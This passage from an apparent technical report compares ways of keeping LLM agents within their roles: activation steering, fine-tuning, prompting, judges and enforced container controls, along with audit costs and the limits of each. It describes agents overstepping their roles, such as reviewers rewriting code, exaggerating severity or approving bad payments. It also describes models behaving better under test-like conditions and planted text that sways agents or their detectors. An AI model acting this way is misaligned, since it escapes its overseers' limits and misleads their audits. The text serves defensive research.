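As the agent writes each new piece of text, the method adjusts its activations h at one layer of the model:

new h = h + α × p × v

The constant α sets the strength of the push. When an agent is following its role, p is near zero, so the method hardly affects it. When a code reviewer has listed a bug and is about to write the corrected program itself, the detector's estimate starts to rise before the new code appears, and the push towards the role grows with it.

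Yang and colleagues compared steering with other remedies in two systems that write software, each using a small open model. The table shows the share of tasks in which at least one agent overstepped.

| Remedy | ChatDev with Qwen 2.5 7B | MetaGPT with Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions only | 42.7% | 25.3% |
| Examples added to the prompt | 25.9% | 18.8% |
| A judge that makes agents redo bad responses | 15.3% | 15.3% |
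| Fine-tuning (further training) | 11.5% | 19.3% |
| Steering | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Fine-tuning worked well in ChatDev, but in MetaGPT it worked slightly worse than adding examples to the prompt, so training doesn't reliably beat a better prompt even for a narrow behaviour. Steering at a constant strength reduced overstepping further, to 5.9% and 6.8%, but it lowered the quality of the work and sometimes produced meaningless text.

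Steering also raised ChatDev's quality score with Qwen from 0.755 to 0.838 and cut the average time per task from 341 to 211 seconds. TeamBench's enforced roles brought no such gain. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this doesn't show that steering is better than enforcement. One possible reason is that a container only makes a forbidden edit fail, whereas steering may stop the agent from spending time on it.

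Steering can also change behaviour that consists only of text. TeamBench's containers couldn't stop an Executor from planning, but a steering vector might. If a reviewer edits files, though, a read-only folder stops every edit, while steering would still let some through.

The method needs access to a model's activations, which customers of a closed model don't have. Yang and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, used another model to label cases of overstepping, and didn't test it under attack. Planted text that changes an agent's behaviour might also change the activations the detector uses.

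### Cost, reach and audit

| | Enforced controls | Training | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Writing the rules, and legitimate work they block | Training runs, and side effects on other behaviour | Preparation for each role and model |
| Reach | Listed actions, whatever the model | Unlisted actions too, but only in the trained model | The behaviour the builder prepared for |
| Under attack | Holds unless the software has a gap or the attack uses permitted actions | Weakens as the attacker adapts | Unknown |
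| Audit | Inspect the rules and test each route | Sample many runs and repeat for each release | Sample many runs and test the detector |

How much enforcement slows a system or reduces task completion depends mostly on how much judgement the rule replaces. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, looking up who was responsible for a resource took no model calls and no noticeable time. Using a small model as the judge took 10 to 30 calls per run, with a median of 0.82 seconds each. FIDES, which has to decide which information may influence an action, lowered GPT-4o's task completion by about 34 points.

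A model's developer can spread the cost of training over every customer, but a company that fine-tunes its own agents pays to train each role. For Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuning took nearly nine times as much computation per role as preparing the steering method, and needed 45 gigabytes of memory instead of 16. These requirements are small for a company that trains models but could matter to one that only uses them.

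Auditing shows the sharpest contrast. Someone can check that the drafting agent's container holds no bank credential by looking inside it. A low violation rate only shows up in repeated tests, and the number of clean runs needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below p is:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 4% takes 74 runs without a violation. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Either result holds only for the kinds of task tested. Each case also needs repeated runs, because Jing found that prompted models behave inconsistently. Models may also behave better when a task resembles a test than they would in ordinary use.

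Enforced rules need testing too, because a design review missed faults in Jing's own system. But a tester who finds such a fault can usually reproduce it, fix it and confirm the fix. When developers train a model against a particular failure, they may not know whether a differently worded case will cause it again.

### Failures that each approach can't reach

Enforcement can't prevent every harmful use of a permission that the agent needs for its job. An agent that may set its own incident's severity can exaggerate it, and a reviewer that may approve payments can approve a bad one. Software can restrict such uses, for instance by requiring a second source for the severity, but each rule covers only a case that somebody foresaw.

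Training can't supply information that an agent never received. A well-trained releasing agent that sees only an amount and an account number cannot know that the goods arrived damaged. Training also leaves every copy of a model with the same weaknesses.

Steering has the same two limits as training, and it corrects only the behaviour that its vector and detector represent. An agent can follow its role perfectly and still carry out a harmful instruction within that role.

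None of the three can tell from wording alone whether a plausible claim is true, a dilemma that Buckley and Schroeder de Witt proved for identical emails. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that isolation doesn't resolve the dilemma, since a system that ignores everything in the email also ignores a real approval. The agent would have to check something the sender can't write to, such as the department head's own entry in an approval system.
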